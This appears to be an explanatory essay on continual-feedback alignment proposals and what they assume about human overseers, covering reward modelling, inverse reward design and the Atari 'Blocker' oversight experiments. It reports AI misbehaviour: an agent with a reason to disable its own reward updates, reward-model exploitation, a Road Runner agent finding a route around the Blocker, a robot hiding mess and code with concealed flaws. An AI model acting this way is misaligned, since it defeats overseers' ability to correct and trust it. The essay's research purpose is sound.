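# What continual-feedback approaches to AI alignment assume about human overseers

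## Steering an AI by feedback instead of specifying values in advance

AI alignment research tries to get AI systems to do what people intend. In one family of proposals, most of them from the 2010s, an AI learns what people want from their corrections as it works, instead of having human values written into it beforehand. The overseer is the person or group whose judgements train or correct the system. Continual feedback is new information about what people want, collected while the system is in use and not only before its release.

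These proposals stem from the worry that a machine acts as programmed. *The Value Learning Problem*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that what people formally specify for a superintelligent machine could be a poor match for what they meant. Continual feedback relies less on the specification and more on a human overseer, who has to pay attention, be able to judge the AI's work, keep up with its speed, and be present for as long as it is in use.

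### Rewards, written and learned

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation, responds with an action and gets a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. The rule that produces the rewards is called the reward function. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward function.

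Outside games, someone has to write the rule that determines an AI's reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. Its reward would have to be some function of its sensor readings, and it isn't clear which. A rough approximation often produces a robot that collects reward without doing what anyone wanted. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) traces part of the problem to users, who understand the task only implicitly. For example, most people can recognize a well-scrambled egg but would struggle to define one.

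A reward model is a way around this. It is a second model, trained on human judgements, that scores the agent's behaviour in the human's place. In the 2017 experiments a person watched two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, called a tie, or declined to compare them. The reward model predicts a reward for each moment of a clip. Write R(A) for the total over clip A. The method then assumes that

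P(person prefers A to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

If clips A and B have equal total predicted rewards, the person is predicted to choose either with equal probability. The predicted chance of choosing A rises to about 73% if its total is higher by 1, and to about 95% if it is higher by 3. Training adjusts the predicted rewards until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues also included a 10% chance that the human answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at a steady rate even when one clip is obviously better.

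Three processes run at the same time. The agent acts and is trained to get higher predicted reward. The software picks pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour and sends them to a person to compare. It also refits the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average, and the experiments with real people took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task with no obvious reward function.

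The most relevant result for continual feedback is that comparisons collected throughout training worked better than comparisons collected only at the start, and kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. As an agent improves, it reaches situations that its early clips never showed, and a reward model fitted to those clips may score the new situations inaccurately. In Pong, agents trained only on early comparisons sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to very long rallies.

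### Ambitious and narrow value learning

In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, described two extremes in how much an AI might try to learn about what people want. At one extreme, the AI learns a person's preferences about very long-term outcomes well enough to keep acting on them if the person died tomorrow. If humanity disappeared, it could even rebuild the sort of civilization people would want. At the other extreme, it learns the smaller goals the person is pursuing at the moment, such as scheduling an appointment.

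The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah built his essay series *Value Learning* around this distinction. In *What is ambitious value learning?* he defined the ambitious version as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour for the AI to maximize. A utility function assigns a number to each way things could go, and Shah used the term interchangeably here with "reward function". If the function captured what people care about, an AI that optimized it could serve them better than they could serve themselves. *Ambitious Value Learning* (Garriga Alonso, 2019), which announced a Cambridge reading group on the series, called this approach the "traditional" research agenda of AI safety.

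Shah thought the agenda was difficult and probably the wrong target, even assuming unlimited computing power and data that nobody could ever gather, such as how a person would behave in an elaborate simulation with false memories of their life so far. The remaining problem is human error. To do better than people, an AI needs to know which of their actions were mistakes, and it can't work this out from their behaviour alone because many different sets of goals are consistent with the same actions.

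He added two more obstacles in a podcast interview, which he summarized in *Alignment Newsletter 38* (2018). People have very different ideas of how the future should go. And a utility function meant for the very long term would have to answer open philosophical questions about personal identity and population ethics.

Narrow value learning is less ambitious. In *What is narrow value learning?* (10 January 2019), Shah described it as producing the behaviour people want in a limited domain, without expecting that behaviour to carry over to novel circumstances. The simplest form is imitation, which limits the AI to the level of the person it copies. An AI that learns from preferences can exceed that level, since a supervisor can often judge a performance that she couldn't give herself.

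The domain of narrow value learning can be small (which food somebody likes) or large (their life goals and how to reach them). If it expands to cover every possible input, narrow value learning starts to look like ambitious value learning, so the two differ in degree. Shah acknowledged that his definitions don't line up neatly, because he defined the ambitious version by what optimal behaviour would be and the narrow version by what the system is actually observed to do. In practice, narrow value learning means learning what a person wants in a particular task or period, and updating as that changes.

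Feedback is useful when people meet a new kind of situation, because they may not yet have formed the standards by which they would judge it. Data collected beforehand, however much there is, cannot include preferences that nobody has formed.

### The car without sensors

Shah made the general case for feedback in an essay on human–AI interaction dated 15 January 2019, near the end of a series on value learning that began the previous autumn. A companion essay on the human side of interaction followed on 24 January, and the conclusion on 3 February. Shah was collating the series for the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion whose launch he reported in *Alignment Newsletter #31* on 5 November 2018 (Shah, 2018).

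The argument starts with a self-driving car that has to get from San Francisco to Los Angeles without sensors. In principle, someone could compute every turn of the wheel before departure, but they would need to predict the weather, the movements of every other car, the friction along each stretch of road and the exact effect of each press on the pedals. Nobody can predict all of this exactly, and small errors compound because a car slightly out of position follows its next instruction from the wrong place.

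A car with sensors that measure its position can detect when it drifts off course and steer back. Building a controller that keeps the car roughly on course is much easier than computing a perfect plan.

Shah gave no equations, but a toy model of the kind found in control theory, the branch of engineering that studies such systems, shows how large the difference is. Let e be the car's distance from its intended line. At each step wind and friction push the car sideways by some amount w, never more than W. Without sensors the pushes add up, and after T steps the car may be as much as T × W off the line. Now let the car measure e at each step and steer back by a fraction k of it:

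next e = (1 − k) × e + w

A car that starts on the line now never strays further than W/k from it, however long the drive. When k is one half, the limit is 2W.

Control theorists have proved much stronger results. For motion tasks, Shah noted, engineers can build feedback controllers that are guaranteed to reach the goal safely even against an adversary, as long as the adversary's force is limited. Without sensors, such a guarantee is usually impossible even in principle, because for any fixed plan there is typically some disturbance that makes it fail.

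The last step applies this to AI. A utility function learned once and then optimized forever resembles the precomputed drive, because it has to specify the right behaviour in every future environment, including ones no human ever considered. The disturbances are changes in what people value and prefer as they encounter new technologies and surroundings. Data from humans about what they want would serve as the sensors.

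### How far the argument reaches

Shah asked that any alignment proposal have some way to take in information about what humans want in radically different circumstances. This is a weaker requirement than having a person continually steer the AI, because the feedback doesn't have to be an explicit component of the AI and human data doesn't have to arrive every few timesteps. The concluding essay also used "human" as shorthand for anything known to share human values, such as an uploaded mind or a sufficiently good imitation of a person.

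Shah narrowed the claim further in the comments. One reader thought he was sorting value learning methods by how much feedback they use, and suggested that scope and feedback were separate questions. Shah replied that he had in mind an AI acting autonomously over a long period ("think centuries") with only narrow value learning to guide it. Such a system must have a feedback mechanism, because the person's instrumental values, the things they want as means to other ends, will change. The claim doesn't cover a program that sorts someone's photographs for an afternoon, or proposals that aim only to avoid catastrophe, for instance by confining an AI or penalizing it for large side effects. He thought such proposals put off the question of how to get good outcomes.

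The Pong experiment gives direct evidence for this, but only over a few hours of training, with a fixed goal and an agent whose behaviour kept changing. The claim about centuries, over which the goal also changes, relies on the analogy. Shah asked readers to treat the strong claims in his conclusion as impressions, not settled beliefs.

He was also frank about where the analogy breaks. A driver knows that the destination is Los Angeles. People do not fully know what they want from an AI, so somebody also has to look after the process by which they find out, and protect it from manipulation. This seems the most serious of the differences. The wind cannot change where Los Angeles is, whereas an AI that talks to its overseer can change what the overseer asks for. (Shah also raised the possibility that humans may simply be unable to give feedback on questions too hard for them, though he was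 optimistic about it.)

In the most obvious explicit design, the AI keeps an estimate of the reward function, updates it continually by narrow value learning, and always acts on the current estimate. This design is flawed because it gives the AI a reason to switch off the updates. A car has no comparable reason to disable its sensors, but this AI would, since all its later actions would then serve its current goal.

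One commenter suggested several repairs. One was to penalize tampering enough to outweigh any gain from it, and Shah found something along those lines promising. Another was to give the AI a reason to want more certainty about its reward, and he agreed that uncertainty could help. The broader idea is an AI whose goals keep changing because it never stops inferring them from people. At the end of 2018, Shah wrote in *Alignment Newsletter 38* that this idea looked promising but that nobody yet knew how to make it work.

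Engineers have since taken the comparison further than Shah did. The position paper *Out of Control* (2025) argues that alignment needs formal control theory. Many practitioners prefer experiment, human feedback and gradual deployment to formal analysis, and the paper responds that control theory already includes adaptive methods, which learn as they go. It also acknowledges the objection that large language models are too complex and high-dimensional for the classical methods. This objection counts against applying control theory's theorems to these models, but it counts less against Shah's argument, which relies only on the point that errors accumulate when nothing corrects them.

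*When control meets large language models* (2026), a survey, also describes the human preference feedback used to train language models as a closed-loop signal, meaning one in which the system's output comes back to correct it. That is a fair description of training, but Shah's argument depends on correction continuing while the AI is in use, and a model whose training has ended gets no further correction until somebody trains it again.

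### Where the loop needs a person

In its explicit form, the loop has four steps: the AI acts, a person observes what it did, the person judges it, and the AI updates before acting again.

Only the first step can happen without a person. To observe, the person has to be present, pay attention, and see enough of what happened. A clip of one or two seconds is enough to judge a backflip, but it would be useless for judging a business plan whose faults take a year to appear.

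Judging requires competence, as the toy model of the car illustrates. Suppose the sensor misreads the car's position by up to V. The limit on the error then rises from W/k to W/k + V. If the sensor always places the car ten centimetres too far left, then on a calm day the car will settle ten centimetres to the right of the line and stay there. Steering back harder doesn't help, because the car is correcting towards the wrong place. An AI that corrects itself by a person's judgements inherits that person's consistent errors in much the same way.

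The update also depends on the person, because any method of learning from feedback assumes something about what the feedback means. Christiano and colleagues assumed that reviewers choose between clips based on the total reward in each, apart from some noise. Random errors roughly cancel out over many comparisons, but consistent biases remain. If reviewers reliably prefer behaviour that merely looks good on film, the reward model can't distinguish this from what they really want, and the agent will learn to produce it.

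The feedback loop has to repeat for as long as the AI is in use, at a pace that bears some relation to the AI's own. A reward model eases this demand considerably, because it can score the 99% of behaviour that no person looks at. The faster the AI's behaviour and surroundings move away from those people have judged, the sooner the reward model needs new judgements.

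## What the feedback proposals assumed about the human overseer

An AI has to interpret the feedback it gets. Someone who rewards a robot for making paperclips might mean that nothing else matters, or just that more paperclips would be good in a particular factory. In the popular story of the AI that turns everything into paperclips, the AI wrongly assumes the first meaning. Shah discussed this problem in his companion essay on the human side of interaction.

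Any assumption about what feedback means is also an assumption about the person who gives it. For example, a robot that treats a demonstration as the best way to do a task relies on the person to demonstrate the best way. Shah called the person's way of giving feedback the human policy, borrowing "policy" from the term for an agent's rule for choosing actions. Each learning method needs the person to follow a different policy.

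### Demonstrating, designing and comparing

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's actions and infers the reward function that those actions maximize, usually assuming that she acts optimally or close to it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this assumption rules out actions meant to teach the program. For example, someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible never shows a watching robot where she keeps the spare coffee.

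Their alternative is a two-player game. The human knows the reward function and the robot doesn't, but both receive the human's reward. In one example, the human first makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the expert slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1.00. If she thinks only of her own turn, she makes two staples. A robot that expects this can conclude only that θ is below 0.5. If it began with no idea of θ, its average estimate is now 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, she loses 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, which is a gain of 4.1.

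The ideal human in this game is therefore a teacher. She must know what she wants and, as *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes, how the robot learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated the best pair of strategies as though someone could program both players in advance, which they called "clearly infeasible in reality". A program played the human in their experiments, so the results show what good teaching could achieve but not whether people teach that way.

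A wrong assumption about the human's behavior may do little harm. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, proved that a robot is safer assuming that the human is pursuing her own reward than assuming that she is teaching. Under the first assumption, its inferences remain reasonably accurate even if she is teaching.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function a person writes as evidence of what she wants, interpreted in light of the situations she had in mind. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to cross dirt and grass and forgets that lava exists. Her training map has no lava, so any reward or penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour there. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from her reward function, and it plans for the worst case among the reward functions consistent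 with hers. In simulation, it drove into lava less often than a robot that took Alice's reward literally.

This method requires much less of Alice than writing a correct reward function would. As Shah put it, she needs to test her reward thoroughly in the training environment and check that the behaviour there is close to optimal, without worrying much about other environments. She still has to recognise good behaviour. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes that the designer implicitly knows the true reward function.

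Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that their 2017 method treats a designer's errors as independent of one another, and they left systematic errors to future work. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid a giant pot of gold, so they expected that robots would need to ask the designer further questions. The designer's job would then continue after the robot's release.

Learning from comparisons requires the least skill from the overseer, who only has to recognize good behaviour. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors a task description of one or two sentences and had them compare several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips.

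The contractors could judge only what the clips showed. The standard reward functions for the simulated robots penalize large torques, the twisting forces at the joints, but the researchers removed these penalties because a viewer can't see torque. The researchers gave the feedback for the backflip themselves, so the most striking result came from people who understood the method well.

### Training the overseer

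Shah suggested training people to give the kind of feedback that a method is designed to use. In a sense this already happens, since AI researchers learn to write reward functions that produce the right behaviour. He compared the problem to human–computer interaction, the study of how to make machines easier for people to control.

He also wanted overseers to answer with extra care. They might think hard about consequences, avoid risks and keep options open, so that the AI learns to do the same when it is uncertain. He hoped that overseers could take less care once the AI had learned the relevant concepts.

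Relaxing could also cause a problem, because a system that interprets feedback by a fixed rule can't distinguish an overseer who has become less careful from one who now cares less about risk. Someone would have to change the rule when the overseer relaxes, and Shah did not discuss how.

Christiano's essay *Approval directed agents*, hosted by Arbital, described an older approach in which an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action "if he considered it at length", then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer doesn't have to deliberate over every action, but the estimates will be poor unless the agent has good evidence of what he would conclude if he did.

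Some methods may not need to specify what feedback means. In debate, AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human, whom *The Oversight Game* (2025) calls a passive judge. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains that amplification splits a hard problem into parts that people can supervise. Shah thought that such systems could learn what feedback means by learning how people reason, much as people understand one another without a formal theory. These methods would still need well-trained humans. A debate judge has to reward whichever AI gave the most true and useful information, because rewarding charm would teach the AIs to be charming.

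### One number for attention and skill

Methods that do specify what feedback means often describe the person with the Boltzmann model of choice, which is also common in psychology and economics. Suppose that one option is better than another by an amount d. The model gives the probability that the person chooses the better one as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × d))

The number b measures how reliably she chooses well. The table gives the probability for four values of b.

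| Overseer | d = 0.5 | d = 1 | d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and skilled (b = 2) | 73% | 88% | 99.8% |
| Tired or out of her depth (b = 0.5) | 56% | 62% | 82% |
| Answering at random (b = 0) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Reliably wrong (b = −2) | 27% | 12% | 0.2% |

The model has no separate terms for attention and skill, so a distracted expert and an attentive novice can have the same b. Apart from its allowance for random answers, the formula that Christiano and colleagues used for comparing clips is this model with b = 1. Fixing b doesn't restrict the predictions their system can make, because the system also learns the values of the clips, and only the product b × d affects the prediction.

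Inverse reward design uses b for the designer's skill. In one version, the robot acts as if the designer had given it b demonstrations of good behaviour on the training map, so it assumes more demonstrations when it rates the designer as more skilled. In the 2016 experiments on cooperative learning, the robot did best when it expected a moderately reliable human, because a robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing and one that expects perfection can't distinguish between the many reward functions that share the same best route.

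Milli justifies the Boltzmann model as the description that adds the least information when all we know about a person is how far her choices fall short of the best option on average. As that average shortfall grows, b falls.

This also explains why no value of b can represent a consistent mistake. The value of b measures how much a person loses through her errors, but not which errors she makes. Suppose a reviewer compares pairs of answers in which the better answer is always worth 1 more than the other. In nine pairs out of ten, she picks the better answer 95% of the time. In the tenth, the worse answer is more fluent, and she picks the better one only 5% of the time.

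Overall she is right 86% of the time, which corresponds to a b of about 1.8, so the model predicts that she will also be right about 86% of the fluent pairs. Fitting those pairs alone would take a b of about −2.9. But a negative b describes someone who tends to prefer the worse option in every kind of comparison, rather than someone with one blind spot, so the model would then predict that she is wrong about nearly all the other pairs too.

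A system that learns from a reviewer who prefers fluent answers will probably learn to favor fluency, and more comparisons of the same kind will only reinforce this. Hiring more reviewers may not help either, since *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that different people's mistakes can be correlated.

Shah knew this problem from his own research. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018), he gave the example of a graduate student who plans badly, works frantically and misses a deadline. A program that assumes she planned well might infer that graduate students like missing deadlines. Behaviour alone can't show what a person wants, because someone who picks an apple over an orange may like apples, or may like oranges and always choose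 the opposite of what he wants.

People manage to understand each other anyway, so Shah looked for assumptions they might be relying on, such as that people choose well when the consequences are obvious and that they make more mistakes as a task gets more complex. In the Boltzmann model, the second assumption means b falls as questions get harder. Suppose an overseer has a b of 3 on easy questions and 0.5 on hard ones. When the options differ by 1, she is right 95% of the time on the easy questions and 62% on the hard ones. A system that estimated her reliability from the easy questions would greatly overestimate it on the hard ones.

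Shah and his colleagues tried to learn people's biases together with their goals. In the 2018 podcast, Shah placed the results somewhere between success and failure, "maybe more on the negative side". Filan (2020) later interviewed him about the resulting paper.

Asking a different question sometimes helps. Milli studied people who give in to temptation, such as someone who prefers a restaurant without cake because she knows she would order cake if it were on the menu. A system can't learn that preference from her orders, however many it observes, but it can learn it from her choices between menus if she foresees the temptation. But the designer of the questions has to suspect that weakness beforehand.

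### Four requirements

Continual feedback needs four things from an overseer: attention, competence, speed and presence. The proposals state some of these requirements explicitly and leave others implicit in their mathematics.

Attention means looking at each case with enough care to judge it. The proposals treat lapses as noise, either through b or through a fixed chance of a random answer. They give no reason to expect the thousandth comparison to get as much care as the first. Christiano and colleagues did note that contractors worked at uneven rates, which could concentrate too many of their judgements on a narrow range of situations.

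The proposals differ in how competent they assume the overseer to be, meaning how well the overseer can tell better from worse. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning assumes this competence, since its human knows the reward function. Christiano's approval-directed agents require less of it, because their overseer rates actions and doesn't have to evaluate the whole future of the world. *An attempt to distill the key idea behind approval*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, goes further and suggests that an overseer only slightly smarter than the AI would be enough. People could then start with a human overseer and a less capable AI, and improve both together. This works only if the AI has no relevant information that the overseer lacks.

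Speed means that judgements arrive before the AI and its surroundings have changed. In the cooperative game, the human and the robot each take one action per step and see everything the other does, so the human keeps pace with the robot by definition. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) treats human time as scarce and considers agents that learn from human evaluations of a small fraction of their decisions. It also suggests giving them feedback on their decisions in aggregate.

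The general argument for feedback depends heavily on the human overseer being present, but most of the formal proposals don't assume this. In one, Alice, the human overseer, can finish her work before the robot is released. Where the feedback consists of comparisons, the human makes them throughout training but not necessarily afterward. In the apprenticeship version of the cooperative game, the robot learns from the human and then acts alone.

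Only the general form of the game keeps the human involved throughout, and in that form her reward function never changes. The robot needs her because it doesn't yet know what she wants. Shah, by contrast, argues for continual feedback because what she wants will change. So none of these models represents the overseer he describes, who keeps correcting an AI for years while her preferences develop.

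### When the doubts appeared

Researchers were working on the limits of human oversight well before Shah wrote about interaction.

| Date | Work | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| About 2014 | Christiano's essays on approval-directed agents | Choosing actions by the overseer's considered rating |
| June 2016 | Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | A human who teaches a robot what she wants |
| June 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Training AI with limited human oversight |
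| June 2017 | Learning from comparisons | A reward model that stands in for most human judgements |
| November 2017 | Inverse reward design | A written reward as evidence of what the designer wants |
| 2018 | First papers on amplification and debate | Help for humans with problems too hard to judge directly |
| November 2018 | Leike and colleagues on reward modelling | AI assistance in evaluating harder tasks |
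| January–February 2019 | Shah's essays on interaction and his conclusion | The general case for feedback, and the human's part in it |

The proposal that assumed the most capable overseer and the paper on limited oversight came out in the same month. By 2019 the first attempts to help overseers were already in print, and Shah referred to them in his essays. The doubts about overseers were therefore raised alongside the proposals, and Shah knew about them when he argued for feedback. He did so partly because he expected AI itself to help overseers.

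### Questions too hard for the overseer

As AI systems become better thinkers than people, they may need answers from people about situations that no person can understand. Shah was optimistic about this problem for two reasons. First, he expected questions this hard to come late. By then, people would probably have taught AI all the simple parts of what they want, which would probably be enough to prevent an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Second, more capable AI would give people better tools for understanding the questions.

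The timing argument is plausible for questions about values. People agree that an AI shouldn't kill everyone long before they agree on how voting should work if a person can make a million copies of herself (an example from the podcast). An AI could learn the simple rule and leave the voting question for later.

But an overseer also has to judge facts, and those can be hard from the beginning. Suppose that an AI submits a long piece of code with a concealed flaw that would let a stranger take control of a power station. The overseer knows that this would be bad, but that doesn't help if they can't find the flaw. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, gives complex code, book summaries and weather forecasts as examples of work that is difficult for people to evaluate. An AI could be asked to do any of these before people have taught it the simple parts of their values.

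The overseer may also fail to notice that a question is hard. In the clip experiments, the software excluded from the data any pair that a person declined to compare. If she recognizes that a pair is hard and skips it, the data therefore loses only a little information. If she doesn't recognize it, her guess is recorded as an ordinary answer. This is especially likely when the work is fluent but mistaken, because she has no reason to hesitate.

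The AI could sometimes notice an omission that Alice had missed. She never realized that she had left out lava, but the robot could work out that her reward function gave it no information about lava. It could then stop and ask her. For this to work, the robot would need to be considering roughly the right range of possible reward functions, and Alice would need to understand the question.

In an August 2019 interview, Shah guessed there was roughly a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those most worried about it. His main reason was that AI would probably develop gradually, leaving time to correct systems already in use. Gradual development would also help with hard questions, since people could build each new tool before they needed it, but it would help less with mistakes that nobody noticed.

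The argument about tools depends on the tools arriving in time. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026), published nearly eight years after Shah's essay, reports progress on scalable oversight in limited scenarios but no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production. Companies may use methods they haven't documented, so this is weaker evidence than a failed trial would be. The paper also reports finding no literature on extending human oversight itself to large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments of automated AI research.

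## How many decisions a person can review

An overseer who pays attention and knows the subject still has only so many hours. If she takes t seconds to judge one decision and an AI makes N decisions, judging all of them costs

C = t × N

Suppose an AI makes 100 million decisions while it learns a task, a normal number for a program learning a video game. A person who spends one second on each decision would need about 27,800 hours, or 14 years of full-time work, to review them all. Reviewing 1% would take 278 hours, or about seven working weeks, and reviewing 0.001% would take 17 minutes.

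The time per decision, t, can't be lowered much, because few useful judgements take less than a second. At one second each, an overseer can review 3,600 decisions an hour, so the 0.001% sample (1,000 decisions) takes 17 minutes. Harder decisions take longer, and at ten minutes each the same sample takes 167 hours. Most proposals therefore reduce N, the number of decisions a person reviews, and use software to extrapolate to the rest.

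### Watching every frame

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) first tried full review, to see how long a person would have to keep it up. They wanted an agent to learn a task without a single catastrophe, even at the start of training. A catastrophe here is an action that the overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances. Ordinary reinforcement learning can't achieve this, because the agent learns to avoid a catastrophic action only after trying it or something like it.

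In this scheme, a person reviews every action the agent proposes before it reaches the game. If the action is catastrophic, she substitutes a safe one and the agent receives a penalty. The software records each proposed action and whether she blocked it, then trains a classifier called the Blocker to imitate her. Once the Blocker performs well on examples held back from its training, it replaces her permanently.

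Two of the researchers played the overseer for about four hours on each Atari game, with the game slowed down so they could keep up. The Blocker then took over for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed. Atari games have no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose one outcome in each game to forbid.

| Game | Forbidden outcome | Result under the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
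| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | Deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame |

Agents with no oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, so these are large improvements. In Road Runner, the agent still died 100 times per million frames.

Road Runner was harder partly because the agent could benefit from dying. A death at the right moment sends it back to repeat part of the first level, where it scores more easily than on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker probably failed to stop this because that position looks unlike the others in the game. The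 death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

The researchers then went back to the 20,000 frames that they had used to train the Blocker, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels, and retrained it. The death rate fell by a factor of 20. (Errors in the judgements themselves are a separate problem from their number, but here a few minutes of care were worth more than hours of extra watching.)

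An agent that keeps learning needs a guard such as the Blocker for as long as it learns. Saunders and colleagues tested agents that were penalized for catastrophic actions but not blocked from taking them. In Pong and Road Runner, the catastrophes never stopped, even though the penalty was higher than anything the agent could earn afterwards. In Pong, they traced this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it learns new things. A trained agent tried to enter the forbidden zone about 12 times per thousand games while it was still learning. With learning switched off, it tried 3 times per thousand, and it never tried when the researchers also removed the randomness from its choices.

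### Why a safer agent costs more to watch

To estimate how the scheme would scale, Saunders and colleagues split N into two factors. Let K be the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples, and let r be the number of decisions the overseer sees for each catastrophe. Then

C = t × r × K

In Pong, reviewing each frame took 0.8 seconds (t), the agent blundered once every 166 frames on average (r), and 120 examples of blunders were needed (K), which gives 4.4 hours of review. The value of r was low because the untrained agent often entered the forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen. After about 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid the zone, and r rose to around 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent that already behaved this well would have taken 110 days of watching around the clock, even for a rule this simple.

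In this scheme, the overseer's workload grows as the AI improves, because she has to review more and more acceptable behaviour for each mistake the Blocker could learn from. This is awkward for continual feedback, since ideally her workload would shrink.

Saunders and colleagues made a second estimate for the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, supposing that walking off a ledge counts as a catastrophe. Agents of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge, and the researchers estimated that a person would need a year or more to watch them. At Pong's 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take about two and a half years of continuous watching. They concluded that their implementation would not scale to other Atari games, let alone to richer environments.

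One suggested way to reduce the overseer's workload is to have the agent look for catastrophes, so that they are more common in the data. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) did something similar in *Look Before You Leap*, using simulated movement tasks. They sometimes started the agent right next to an obstacle, and they hid the penalty for hitting it so that the agent wouldn't learn to avoid it too quickly. The overseer could label each case in about a tenth of a second, so oversight took around three hours for the simpler tasks and five for a four-legged robot. Starting the agent next to an obstacle is useful in a simulator but would be dangerous when teaching a real car to avoid pedestrians.

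Xu and colleagues also found a limit of the older scheme that the Atari tests had not revealed. Saunders and colleagues had chosen only catastrophes that an overseer can prevent at the last moment, for example by pushing the paddle upwards just before it enters the zone, which takes no skill at Pong. An overseer can't always prevent a lost point this way, because the decisive mistake may have happened hundreds of frames earlier. When Xu and colleagues adapted the older scheme to their own tasks, it worked with a puck that could stop at once but failed with one that needed several steps to brake. Their own method simulates several steps ahead and applies the Blocker to those simulated steps. In the puck tasks, it came close to zero catastrophes.

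Another suggestion was to call the overseer only when the agent approaches unfamiliar territory, such as a new room in *Montezuma's Revenge*. That could save most of her time, but the program that decides when to call would then have to catch every new kind of catastrophe, either by blocking the action itself or by making sure she is watching.

### A limited budget of oversight

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) named the general problem scalable oversight. A designer knows how to evaluate the AI's work correctly, for instance by asking a person, but the evaluation takes too much time or money to use often. This differs from having the wrong goal, because the designer has the right goal but can't often check the AI's work against it.

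"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses the recurring example of a robot that cleans offices. Its designers want to maximize something like how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every cleaning, so training has to rely on quicker signals, such as whether any dirt is visible or whether the user seems pleased. But the robot should throw away a stray candy wrapper and keep a stray phone, and a count of visible dirt wouldn't distinguish between them. Asking everyone in the building whether they have lost anything would catch the mistake, but this can only be done occasionally.

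The paper's main framework for this is semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of its episodes (complete attempts at the task) or steps, but the designers still grade it on all of them. Suppose the robot cleans 10,000 offices and each inspection takes two hours. Inspecting every office would take 20,000 hours, while inspecting 50 would take 100 hours. An agent that ignored the other 9,950 cleanings would learn very slowly. The aim is for the agent to learn enough from those uninspected cleanings that it improves almost as fast as if someone had inspected every office.

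The robot can use the uninspected cleanings to learn what its actions do, such as that mopping makes the floor wet and that wet floors dry. Then it needs the 50 inspections only to learn which results people like. The designers can also train a reward model on the inspected cleanings and use it to score the rest.

Part of the robot's job is to learn which easily obtained signals are reliable, and under what conditions. From the inspections it might learn that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the full verdict well, and that a lack of visible dirt predicts it nearly as well without taking any of the user's time. Amodei and colleagues hoped that this would also encourage honesty. A robot that hides a mess under the rug may please the user but will fail the inspection, as long as the inspector looks there. The user's answer then becomes a less reliable predictor, and the robot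 loses a source of easily obtained information.

The designer can pick the labelled episodes at random or, as the paper prefers, let the agent request the ones it would learn most from. In Space Invaders, an agent might request its score for a frame in which an enemy ship blew up, then for one with a bigger ship, and work out the scoring rules from a handful of such requests. One proposed experiment gives an agent only a few true rewards and lets it rely on the score shown on the screen. A harder version also lets the agent change the displayed score without changing the real one.

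*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also considers a hierarchy of agents. The top agent makes a few broad decisions and delegates the details to agents below it, rewarding them for completing their parts. A person would have to judge only the broad decisions, so N would be small. But the lower agents might not serve the real goals of the agent above them, so the original alignment problem could recur between agents.

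### Asking once in a hundred thousand decisions

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper, had proposed a more extreme way to save human time. In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, he described a system that flips a biased coin before each action and consults a person only if it lands heads, which happens with a probability of, say, 0.001%. Whether or not it consults the person, the system predicts what they would say if consulted and acts on that prediction.

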